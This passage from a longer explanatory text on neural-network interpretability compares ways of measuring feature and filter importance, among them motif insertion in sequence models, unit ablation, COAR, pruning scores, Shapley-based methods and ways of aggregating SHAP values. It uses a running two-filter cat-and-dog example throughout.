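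In another test, they cut images of a class into segments, grouped similar segments into concepts, and ranked the concepts by importance. Pasting the top five concepts onto a blank image recovered over 74% of the original accuracy in all three networks, and deleting the top five from the photographs reduced accuracy by over 45%. Both effects were smaller when TCAV ranked the concepts. Deleting segments is a form of ablation, so this is the best evidence that the ranking reflects what the networks rely on, although photographs with missing segments are again unusual inputs.

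### Inserting motifs into sequences

Convolutional networks can also process DNA and RNA, by sliding filters along a string of letters instead of across an image. The motifs they detect are often sites where a protein attaches. Unlike a texture, a motif is an exact sequence of letters, so a researcher can insert it into any sequence without changing the letters on either side.

Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, trained a network, ResidualBind, to predict how strongly a protein binds to a strand of up to 41 letters of RNA. One of the proteins, RBFOX1, binds to a known motif, UGCAUG. To see what the network had learned, the researchers first made attribution maps by changing one letter of a sequence at a time and recording the change in the prediction. They examined two sequences with high predicted scores. In one, the map highlighted a perfect copy of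 the motif. The other had no perfect copy but several imperfect ones, which suggested that the network adds up the effects of several binding sites.

The maps couldn't confirm this because each one gives the separate effects of single letters in one sequence, and these don't have to add up to the effect of a six-letter motif. Koo and colleagues also note that other features of the sequence influence the scores, so a score from one sequence may not apply to another. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2019) had made the same criticism of methods that group similar pieces of many attribution maps. Such grouping can reveal a recurring motif but doesn't measure how much the motif changes the prediction.

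Global importance analysis measures this directly:

*I* = (1/*N*) Σ over *n* of [ *f*(*xₙ* with the motif inserted) − *f*(*xₙ*) ]

Here *f* is the network's prediction and the *xₙ* are *N* background sequences (1,000 in the paper). Each difference is the motif's effect in one sequence, which Koo and colleagues call its local importance, and the average of these differences is its global importance. Because the motif stays the same while the letters around it vary, the influence of those letters tends to average out.

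Each inserted copy of UGCAUG, up to three, raised the predicted binding by roughly the same amount, which confirmed that the network adds up the effects of separate binding sites. Two copies placed too close together had less effect, as one would expect if two proteins got in each other's way. When Koo and colleagues tried every possible six-letter pattern, UGCAUG had the highest importance. They also changed single letters in the motif, and the changes in importance correlated with laboratory measurements of how strongly the protein binds the variants (p = 0.0015).

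Unlike removal, insertion measures what a feature would do if it were present, so it can give a high score to a feature that few inputs have. Adding a tag to the 80 of the 100 photographs that lack one raises the average score by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Adding the fur pattern wherever it is missing raises the average by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Removal gives 0.8 for the tag and 1 for the fur, so the tag ranks first by insertion and second by removal.

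In *TSPTFBS 2.0*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network to recognise stretches of maize DNA that bind a protein called bHLH145. To measure the global importance of motifs, they inserted them at five positions in 1,000 sequences that don't bind the protein. The protein's own motif occurs in about 46% of the binding sequences. Another motif, which resembles the binding site of a different protein, occurs in only about 10% but also had a high global importance. Removing it from the dataset would leave roughly 90% of the binding sequences unchanged.

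Cheng and colleagues think the two motifs work together, because both occur in 260 of the 6,344 binding sequences and in only four of the others. But if the two motifs occurred independently among the binding sequences, about 294 would contain both, so 260 isn't evidence of cooperation. Global importance analysis tests this better by inserting both motifs and checking whether their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

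The average also depends on the background sequences. Another protein, VTS1, binds to its motif when the RNA folds into a hairpin and the motif lies in the loop. Koo and colleagues designed sequences that fold this way and inserted the motif in either the loop or the paired stem. The network predicted stronger binding for the loop, although its training data contained no information about folding. An average over random sequences would give one number for the motif and hide this difference. Their main experiments gave consistent results across seven kinds of background, including shuffled sequences and real ones with weak or strong binding. They caution that the choice of background may matter more in other datasets, because the RNA sequences in theirs were designed to be unusually diverse.

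In a further experiment, the letters G and C near one end of the strand affected the predicted binding for nearly every protein. Koo and colleagues don't know why, but suspect the effect could come from the laboratory procedure that produced the data. If so, the network's predictions depend on a feature that doesn't affect the protein's actual binding. Koo and Ploenzke describe global importance as an average causal effect on the network's predictions, and recommend laboratory experiments before treating such an effect as biological.

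## Filters that matter to one image, one class or the whole network

A researcher can switch off a filter and measure how much worse the network does on any set of images, from a single picture to the whole test set. In the two-filter network, zeroing the fur filter cuts accuracy on the 100 photographs from 90% to 50%. Accuracy on dogs falls from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on cats stays at 80%.

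The ten dogs the network still classifies correctly are the ones with tags. The fur pattern contributes 2 to every dog's score (against the all-zero baseline), but only the dogs without tags need it to be labeled "dog".

The fur filter's importance is therefore 40 points for the whole collection, 80 for dogs and 0 for cats. When all classes are the same size, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, so a loss in one class is harder to see in the overall drop when there are many classes. If dogs were one of 365 equally common classes and the other classes lost nothing, the same 80-point loss would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

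### The dispute over selective units

Papers on this subject often call a filter a unit or a neuron. A selective unit responds mainly to one class, and many studies of what networks learn have highlighted such units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether networks depend on them more than on others, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured each unit's selectivity as

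selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average response to the class it responds to most, and μ₂ is its average response to all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. In the 100 photographs, the fur filter scores 1. The tag filter scores 0, because its average response is 0.2 for both dogs and cats.

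Morcos and colleagues zeroed one channel at a time in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, and recorded how the loss on test images changed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between a channel's selectivity and the increase in loss was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels raised the loss no more than removing others.

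Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Depth alone may explain part of the correlation, since selectivity was lower in early layers and ablations there did more damage. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that interpreting networks through such units could be misleading. They had measured selectivity for classes, and cautioned that units selective for features might behave differently.

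A selective unit can be unimportant because selectivity describes only its responses, not what later layers do with them. If the fur filter's weight were 0 instead of 2, its selectivity would still be 1. In the second set of photographs, where every dog and no cat has both the fur pattern and a tag, both filters have a selectivity of 1, but zeroing either one alone does not reduce accuracy.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They also zeroed one unit at a time, but measured accuracy separately for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Zeroing it reduced overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23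 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over all 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

Zeroing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by no more than about one point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. When they removed units one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random groups of units made almost no difference.

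The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look impressive partly by chance, since any disturbance hurts some classes more than others. A 10-point drop means 20 more mistakes in Places, which has 200 test images per class, but only five more in ImageNet, which has 50. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units instead of single units. The largest class drops were smaller, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

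They described the relationship between selectivity and the largest class drop as particularly strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) called it weak, with an absolute correlation of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

The two sets of results are compatible. The change in overall loss shows that selectivity is a poor guide to which units matter most across all classes, but a selective unit may still matter for its own class. The largest drop in accuracy for any single class can reveal this dependence, even when the unit hardly affects overall accuracy.

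The networks also differed. Most of the convolutional networks in the first study used batch normalization, which rescales each channel's responses. The AlexNet in the reply's main experiments didn't, and when Zhou and colleagues added it, the largest drops in class accuracy shrank. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the networks rather than the measures.

### Selective filters during training

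In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks have selective filters if they can do without them. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and removed filters either in order of selectivity or at random. In the first three of the network's four blocks of layers, removing the most selective filters did less damage than removing random ones. In the last block it did more damage, as one would expect of layers that have to separate the classes.

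They repeated the test at different stages of training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell over the next few passes in every block except the last. Removing selective filters did more damage in this early period than later, although removing random filters still did more damage in the first three blocks.

In another experiment, they added a strong penalty for selectivity in those three blocks. The penalty made networks less accurate when it was there from the start, but adding it after the first pass made almost no difference. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective filters in the early and middle layers are mostly left over from the start of training. They measured overall accuracy, so their results don't rule out the drops in accuracy on individual classes that Zhou and colleagues found.

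Removing one unit at a time can also miss how units work together. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed pairs of units from a small non-convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Removing a pair had a stronger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone. Some removals improved accuracy on one class but reduced it on others. Removing one unit, for example, raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points.

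### Attributing one image's output to filters

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, remove many filters together to find out how much each one contributes to the output for a single image. Their method is called COAR (component attribution via regression). For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it works like this:

1. Choose an image and an output to measure. They use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means that the network labels the image correctly.
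2. Zero a random 5% of the network's 22,720 filters, run the network on the image and record the margin.
3. Repeat this with 100,000 random sets of filters.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of filters that are still active.
5. Zero new random sets of filters and compare the model's predictions with the actual margins.

The linear model is

margin ≈ *c* + Σ over *i* of *wᵢmᵢ*

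where *c* is a constant and *mᵢ* is 1 if filter *i* is active and 0 if it is zeroed. The weight *wᵢ* is filter *i*'s attribution for that image. The list of weights is thus a feature attribution whose features are filters instead of pixels.

The tagged dog shows why it helps to remove filters in groups. Let the output be 1 if the network labels the photograph "dog" and 0 if it doesn't. The output is 1 if at least one of the two filters is active, and 0 if neither is. Removing one filter at a time gives each an attribution of 0, because the other is enough for the label. The best linear fit to all four combinations gives each filter a weight of 0.5, with a constant of 0.25. It predicts 1.25 with both filters active, 0.75 with either alone and 0.25 with neither. Each prediction is off by 0.25 because the fit adds 0.5 for every active filter, even though the second doesn't change the label.

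For the ResNet-50, the correlation between COAR's predicted margins and the actual margins averaged 0.65 across images. The best of the simpler methods, which zeroes each filter alone and adds up the effects, reached 0.34. Two methods based on integrated gradients did poorly. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when Shah and colleagues removed 10% of the filters at a time, and it fell only to 0.68 when they removed 15%.

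A correlation of 0.65 means that the linear model accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the margin. The test also favours COAR, because it uses the same kind of random sets used to fit COAR. A COAR weight estimates what a filter adds when about 1,100 others are missing. Removing one filter alone is a simpler and more accurate way to measure how much the intact network depends on it for one image.

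Shah and colleagues also used the attributions to choose filters to delete. For one picture, zeroing three filters changed the network's label from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". To target a whole class, they compared each filter's average attribution over images of chain-link fences with its average over other images. Zeroing the eight filters whose averages differed most reduced accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. This ablation confirms that accuracy on the class depended on the eight filters as a group, even if the individual attributions are imprecise.

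The same approach can find filters that respond to a shortcut. Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the training pictures of aeroplanes contained a blue square. Adding the square to test pictures cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Zeroing 25 filters raised it to 84% and changed accuracy on pictures without the square by no more than one percentage point.

### Pruning scores

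Pruning means deleting filters to make a network smaller and faster. It requires an importance score for every filter, and the scores change as other filters disappear. Running a separate ablation for each filter every time would take too long, so Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, estimate the result from derivatives. They define a filter's importance as

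*I* = (loss with the filter − loss without the filter)²

Suppose the network multiplies the filter's output by a number *z*, which is normally 1. Deleting the filter changes *z* from 1 to 0. If *g* is the derivative of the loss with respect to *z*, the loss should change by about −*g*, and the estimated importance is *g*². The program computes *g* for one batch of images at a time and averages the squares:

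*I* ≈ average over batches of *g*²

A single backward pass gives *g* for every filter at once, and training needs most of these calculations anyway.

The program has to square *g* before averaging it. Training stops when small changes no longer reduce the loss, so the average of *g* over the training data is close to zero for every filter. If *g* is 1 in half the batches and −1 in the other half, its average is 0 but the average of its squares is 1. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports this argument in defence of first-order scores, which had seemed odd because earlier methods ignored the first-order term. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) still treats that term as approximately zero and derives a second-order score instead.

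Because of the squaring, a filter that lowers the loss in some batches and raises it in others can get a high score even if deleting it would leave the average loss unchanged. A harmful filter can also score as high as a useful one.

Molchanov and colleagues compared their scores with the results of zeroing each filter in turn, using a few thousand ImageNet images. The table gives rank correlations with these results for their scores and for the common shortcut of judging a filter by the size of its weights.

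| Network | Derivative score, all layers together | Derivative score, average within a layer | Size of weights, all layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.587 |
| VGG-11 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.300 |

The agreement depends on whether the multiplier *z* comes before or after batch normalization. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation for one group of layers was 0.955 with *z* after it and 0.275 with *z* before it. This is probably because batch normalization rescales the channel, which cancels small changes in *z* and makes the derivative misleadingly small.

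The estimate can also fail when a deletion changes the loss a lot. In the two-filter network, the average loss is 0.556. Zeroing the fur filter raises it by 0.404, and zeroing the tag filter lowers it by 0.243. With the 100 photographs treated as one batch, the derivatives predict a rise of 0.216 for the fur filter and a fall of 0.378 for the tag filter. The squared estimates are 0.05 and 0.14, so a program that deleted the lowest-scoring filter would delete the fur filter and leave the network with 50% accuracy. The true squared changes are 0.16 and 0.06, so a program using those would delete the tag filter instead.

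This test is unfair because the network's weights weren't learned from these photographs and each filter makes up half of the network. In a network with thousands of filters, deleting one usually changes little, and a slope predicts small changes well.

Molchanov and colleagues deleted filters from a ResNet-101 in small groups, training the network further and recalculating the scores between deletions. They cut its computation by 40% and its weights by 30%, while its error rate rose only from 22.63% to 22.65%. The extra training lets the remaining filters take over from the deleted ones, so the result doesn't show that the original network didn't use the deleted filters. A nearly unchanged overall error rate also doesn't rule out large losses in a few classes.

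### Shapley values for filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use Shapley values to divide a network's accuracy among its filters. A filter's Shapley value is the change in accuracy from adding it, averaged over all orders of adding the filters. They don't retrain the network.

With neither filter active, the two-filter network classifies every image as a cat, so its accuracy on dogs is 0%. Adding the fur filter first raises that accuracy to 100%, and the tag filter then adds nothing. If the tag filter is added first, it raises accuracy to 20%, and the fur filter adds the remaining 80 points. Averaged over the two orders, the fur filter's value for dogs is 90 points and the tag filter's is 10.

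| Points of accuracy | Dogs | Cats | All 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur filter, zeroed alone | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Tag filter, zeroed alone | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Fur filter, Shapley value | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Tag filter, Shapley value | 10 | −20 | −5 |

The tag filter has a positive Shapley value for dogs because the network could use it to identify ten of them if the fur filter were missing. In the second set of photographs, where zeroing either filter alone does not reduce performance, each has a Shapley value of 25 points.

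In each row of the table, the last figure is the average of the two before it. Because Shapley values add up across games, a filter's value for a class is likewise the average of its values for that class's images. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that several hospitals could use this property to combine their results without sharing patients' data.

Their main test used Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. They sampled random orders of the filters, skipped stages where too few filters were active for the network to work, and concentrated the sampling on filters that might belong in the top 100. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

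These losses are much larger than the one point or less that Zhou and colleagues found for single units, but Ghorbani and Zou remove 10 or 20 carefully chosen filters together, from a different network. They also replace each filter's output with its average instead of zero, which did more damage than zeroing in Morcos and colleagues' experiments. But removing 20 random filters did no harm, which suggests that the method of removal alone doesn't explain the collapse.

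For single classes, they used accuracy on the class as the total and left out the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of the remaining filters for zebras, carousels, police vans or dumbbells made the network much worse at recognising that class but left overall accuracy intact. One of the critical filters for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. One for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, probably because people often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

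Researchers can also calculate a filter's value for a group of images that cuts across classes. Ghorbani and Zou did this for a smaller network that classified faces as male or female, using a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour. They then zeroed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the original test faces fell slightly from 98.0%.

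## Turning many attributions into one importance score

Unlike Shapley values for filters, most attributions can't simply be averaged over a dataset to get an importance score. A feature's attribution can be positive in one image and negative in the next, so researchers have to choose how to combine the values. Attributions also usually divide up the network's score for a class, and that score can change a lot without changing the network's accuracy.

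### Four ways to combine attributions

Write *φᵢ*(*xₙ*) for the attribution of feature *i* in image *n*, and *N* for the number of images. The simplest ways to combine the attributions are

signed mean = (1/*N*) Σ over *n* of *φᵢ*(*xₙ*)

mean absolute value = (1/*N*) Σ over *n* of |*φᵢ*(*xₙ*)|

mean square = (1/*N*) Σ over *n* of *φᵢ*(*xₙ*)²

maximum = the largest |*φᵢ*(*xₙ*)| in any image

The table shows all four for the two-filter network and its 100 photographs, computed first from contributions relative to the all-zero baseline and then from SHAP values relative to the dataset average.

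| | Fur, zero baseline | Tag, zero baseline | Fur, SHAP | Tag, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Mean square | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | 2.56 |
| Maximum | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 |

With the zero baseline, each filter's mean absolute value equals the average change in score from zeroing that filter. The SHAP figures of 1 and 1.28 exactly match the average changes in score after shuffling, because each feature has only two possible values and the score is a weighted sum. If the features had more possible values, the SHAP figures would usually be smaller than the changes from shuffling.

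Mean absolute SHAP measures importance here in the sense of how far a feature moves the score. It ranks the tag first, although zeroing the tag filter raises accuracy from 90% to 100%. A tag contributes 3.2 to the score of a tagged cat, which the network gets wrong, and 3.2 to the score of a tagged dog, which it gets right, and the average counts both equally. The ranking is therefore useful for finding what can influence the score, but misleading for finding which filter makes the network accurate.

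The signed SHAP means are both zero because SHAP compares each photograph with the average of the same 100 photographs. The tag's SHAP value is 3.2 in 20 of them and −0.8 in the other 80, and these cancel. The same cancellation occurs in any network if its features are independent of each other. A signed mean can still be useful for part of the dataset. Over the 50 dogs, it is 1 for the fur pattern. It is 0 for the tag because tags are no more common on dogs than on cats.

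Squaring, which pruning scores also use, gives more weight to rare, large contributions, so the tag ranks first even with the zero baseline. For SHAP, the mean squares add up to 3.56, the variance of the score over the 100 photographs. The fur pattern accounts for 1 of this and the tag for 2.56. This breakdown requires independent features and a score that is a weighted sum.

The maximum is useful for finding a feature that matters greatly in a few images, but one odd image can determine it. If only one photograph had a tag, the tag's maximum from the zero baseline would still be 4, while its mean absolute value would fall to 0.04.

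All of these formulas except the signed mean discard the direction of the effect. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can have the largest mean absolute SHAP value and no overall direction. In its example, the output depends on the square of a feature whose values are symmetric around zero. Similarly, if a score rose when a photograph was either much darker or much brighter than average, brightness would rank high. But the ranking wouldn't show whether to expect a higher score from a brighter picture, and a straight line fitted to the scores would be flat.

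### When averaging is exact

To measure importance for accuracy or loss, one can attribute the loss instead of the score. Importance is a difference between two average losses, so it equals the average change in each image's loss when the feature is removed. Zeroing the tag filter raises the loss by 0.31 for each tagged dog and lowers it by 2.74 for each tagged cat. The average change over all 100 photographs is −0.243, the same as ablation gives.

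The same reasoning works for Shapley values, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, show for SAGE (short for Shapley additive global importance). Let *Lₙ*(*T*) be the loss on image *n* when the network has only the features in the set *T*. The value of those features for that image is how much they reduce the loss compared with having no features:

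*vₙ*(*T*) = *Lₙ*(no features) − *Lₙ*(*T*)

Feature *i*'s Shapley value for the image is

*φᵢ*(*vₙ*) = Σ over *T* of *w*(*T*) · [ *vₙ*(*T* with *i*) − *vₙ*(*T*) ]

where *w*(*T*) is the weight that the Shapley formula gives to the set *T*. The weights are the same for every image, so the average over the images can move inside the sum:

(1/*N*) Σ over *n* of *φᵢ*(*vₙ*) = Σ over *T* of *w*(*T*) · [ *V*(*T* with *i*) − *V*(*T*) ]

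Here *V*(*T*) is the average of *vₙ*(*T*) over all images, which is how much the features in *T* reduce the average loss. The right-hand side is the Shapley value for *V*. So averaging the attributions of each image's loss gives the same result as dividing the reduction in average loss among the features.

For the two-filter network, suppose that missing features are handled by averaging the probability of "dog" over the photographs that match on the known ones. The average loss is 0.711 with no features, 0.382 with only the fur pattern, 0.918 with only the tag, and 0.556 with both. The fur pattern reduces the loss by 0.329 if it comes first and by 0.362 if it comes second, so its SAGE value is 0.346. The tag increases the loss in either order, and its value is −0.190. Calculating a Shapley value for each photograph and then averaging gives the same answer:

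| Image | How many | Fur | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a tag | 10 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Dog without a tag | 40 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Cat with a tag | 10 | 0.47 | −2.62 |
| Cat without a tag | 40 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Average | 100 | 0.346 | −0.190 |

The attributions have to keep their minus signs, because taking absolute values before averaging would give the tag 0.43 and rank it above the fur pattern again. The negative average is useful because it identifies a feature that makes the network worse. Covert and colleagues suggest using SAGE to find corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly.

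Linearity also saves computing time. Since only the average matters, a program doesn't have to compute an accurate Shapley value for any one image. It can pick a random image and a random order of the features, record how the loss changes as each feature is added, and repeat. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. Unlike attributions of the score, this method requires correct labels.

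As with SHAP, the result depends on how missing features are filled in. Suppose a network uses only the fur pattern, and we use the second set of photographs, where the fur pattern and the tag always occur together. Covert and colleagues define SAGE by filling in missing features with values that fit the known ones. The tag then reveals the fur pattern, so the two features get equal SAGE values even though the network ignores tags. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes SAGE for this. In practice, Covert and colleagues' program fills in values without regard to the known features, so the unused tag gets zero. Both versions are exact averages of local scores, but the first is closer to informativeness and the second to reliance.

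### Requirements that conflict

Harel and colleagues argue that local and global scores should always be related in this way. They write that it would be confusing if a model for predicting loan repayments relied heavily on borrowers' ages overall but age did not affect its prediction for any borrower. They therefore require the value of every set of features over a dataset to be the average of its values for single inputs, and the importance of every feature to be the average of its local scores.

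They prove that these two requirements conflict with marginal contribution importance (MCI), which scores a feature by the most it adds to any set of other features. MCI is meant for scientists who, for example, don't want to overlook a gene because another gene carries the same information. It is the smallest score that satisfies two conditions: a feature's importance must be at least what the feature adds to all the others, and leaving other features out of the study must not increase that importance.

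Their counterexample has two inputs and two features, A and B. The table shows the value of each set of features.

| Features known | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first input, A adds at most 1, when B is already known. In the second, it also adds at most 1, when nothing else is known. The average of A's local scores is therefore 1. In the column of averages, A adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so its global score is 0.5. For B, the average of the local scores is 1.5 and the global score is 1. (The paper prints 1.25 for B's average, but its own numbers give 1.5.) A feature may add the most when different features are already known in different inputs, so the average of the maxima can exceed the maximum of the averages.

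The proof rules out combining both of Harel and colleagues' requirements with MCI, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that no importance score can be consistent between settings. SAGE meets both requirements because the Shapley value is linear. If the global score is an average, two features carrying the same information have to share the credit instead of each getting full credit.

A second theorem concerns how the scores for a model relate to the scores for the data. The two networks described earlier both label the second set of photographs perfectly, one using only the fur pattern and the other only the tag. If an unused feature must score zero, the tag scores zero for the first network and the fur pattern for the second. Harel and colleagues also require the scores for a perfect model to equal the scores for the data. Both features must then score zero for the data, although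 either one is enough to identify every dog. SAGE with matched values for missing features avoids this contradiction by dropping the rule that an unused feature scores zero. It gives both features equal credit in both networks.

### A feature that scores zero on every input

People often average each feature's absolute SHAP values and drop the features with the lowest averages. This assumes that an average of zero means the output doesn't depend on the feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove this assumption false in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. In their main example, the data points have two features and lie on a ring when plotted. The output changes with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

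The trick is easier to check with fewer values. Suppose a network's two input features are the colour of an animal's tag and whether a tag is present. Every photograph matches one of the first three rows of the table. The last three rows are combinations that never occur, but the network would still produce an output for them.

| Colour | Tag present | Share of photographs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
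| Red | Yes | 25% | 1 |
| Blue | Yes | 25% | −1 |
| None | No | 50% | 0 |
| Red | No | 0 | −3 |
| Blue | No | 0 | 3 |
| None | Yes | 0 | 0 |

A photograph with a red tag has an output of 1, and the average output over all photographs is 0. If SHAP adds the colour first, it fills in the presence of a tag from the background, where half the photographs have one. The output is 1 with a tag and −3 without, which averages to −1, so the colour contributes −1. If SHAP adds the colour second, the output goes from 0 to 1, so the colour contributes 1. The average of the two contributions is zero. For blue tags the signs are reversed, and for photographs without a tag every step is zero. Colour therefore has a SHAP value of zero in every photograph, although it is the only difference between a photograph that scores 1 and one that scores −1. SHAP attributes the whole difference in score to the presence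 of a tag.

The missing red tag causes this failure. SHAP evaluates the network on combinations of features that don't occur in the data, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel a feature's effect within the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a computer to search for functions where this happens, so their examples show that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in trained networks. It can't happen with the original 100 photographs, because they include all four combinations of fur pattern and tag.

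They fix this by shuffling every feature separately before calculating SHAP, so that the inputs include all the combinations SHAP uses. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero on all of these combinations if and only if the output does not depend on the feature. In the example, an eighth of the shuffled inputs are red with no tag, and colour's SHAP value for these is −2. Another eighth are blue with no tag, and its value for these is 2. This raises colour's mean absolute SHAP value from 0 to 0.5.

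They also cover averages that are small but not zero. For a model with *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most *ε*, there is a function *g* that ignores the feature and satisfies

average of (*f* − *g*)² over the shuffled data < *d*² · *ε*

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for approximating SHAP, even if its approximation is poor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend either as the first choice for discarding features. They want to make a common practice safer, and the extra shuffling adds almost no computation for a table with a few columns.

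This repair helps little with pixels. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so *d*² is about 9.4 million. The squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if *ε* is below about 0.0000001. Even if contributions adding up to 1 were spread evenly over the image, each number would get about 0.0003, far above that threshold. Shuffling every pixel position separately also puts pixels from different photographs next to each other, which turns the pictures into noise. The bound limits the error only on that noise, so a function could match the network there and still differ from it on every real photograph.

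Shuffling makes more sense for a few filters or for properties such as colour and background, provided someone can produce the mixed inputs. The network may not have been trained on such inputs either, but they at least resemble something it could be asked to classify.

### Averaging over groups of similar inputs

Even an exact average can hide differences between kinds of image. The tag's SAGE value of −0.190 combines a large harm on ten cat images with smaller benefits and harms on others. Averaging only over inputs where the feature plays the same role avoids this problem.

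*Regional Explanations* proposes a way to find such groups. It begins with an objection to SHAP as a local method. Suppose a network uses one cue in daytime photographs and another in nighttime ones. Half of the photographs are taken in the day and half at night, each cue appears in half of them, and whichever cue the network is using adds 4 to the score when present. In a daytime photograph that contains the night cue, the network ignores that cue, but SHAP gives it 0.5 because it also considers orders in which the cue is added before the time of day.

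The paper treats this as an error because a local score should not credit a feature that plays no part in the prediction. I​t is an error if the scores are meant to describe how the network handles daytime photographs. But SHAP compares the photograph with an average that includes night photographs, and 0.5 is correct for that comparison.

The paper's alternative, R-LOCO, applies LOCO's comparison of models trained with and without a feature to each input separately. This gives each input a list of differences, one per feature, and a clustering algorithm groups inputs with similar lists. Every input in a group receives the group's average importance for each feature. The average describes the group's members well if their lists vary little. Statistical results about the reliability of global scores apply within each group.

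Like LOCO, it measures how informative features are rather than how much an existing network relies on them. It also assigns each new input to the group whose members are closest to it. This works for tabular data but would be unreliable for raw pixels, because two photographs of the same scene can differ at almost every position.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* averages over image regions with the same name. Another program finds regions such as "eyes" or "watermark" in each photograph, and the method averages the heat map inside each one:

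*āᵢ* = (sum of the attributions inside segment *i*) / (number of pixels in segment *i*)

It takes the absolute value only after combining the attributions within a segment, so positive and negative ones cancel, and enters the results in a segment attribution table. Relative aggregation combines the tables by averaging a segment's score over the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the segment as zero where it is absent. For the contributions in the two-filter network, relative aggregation gives 2 for the fur pattern and 4 for the tag, and absolute aggregation gives 1 and 0.8. The order reverses because relative aggregation ignores how rare tags are.

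Absolute aggregation also depends on how often the segmentation program finds a segment. For 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, six attribution methods largely agreed on which parts mattered most to VGG16. The paper warns that some of this agreement may come from the segmentation, because all six methods automatically rank a segment last when the program fails to detect it.

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained convolutional networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra photographs. They varied the proportion of zebras with a watermark, then made LRP heat maps for a test set in which every image had a watermark. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had it. Accuracy remained fairly stable up to 25%, when adding watermarks to the test images changed it by only 3.6%. At the highest proportions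 the change reached 50%, because the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

A network can use a shortcut without losing much accuracy if other features are enough to predict the right label, as they are for the tagged dogs. Measuring how the score changes when the watermark is removed might therefore have revealed the shortcut just as early, without heat maps. The researchers also included "watermark" in their list of 12 segments, so the experiment tests whether the tables can confirm a suspected shortcut. They could reveal an unsuspected one only if the segmentation program had already labeled it.

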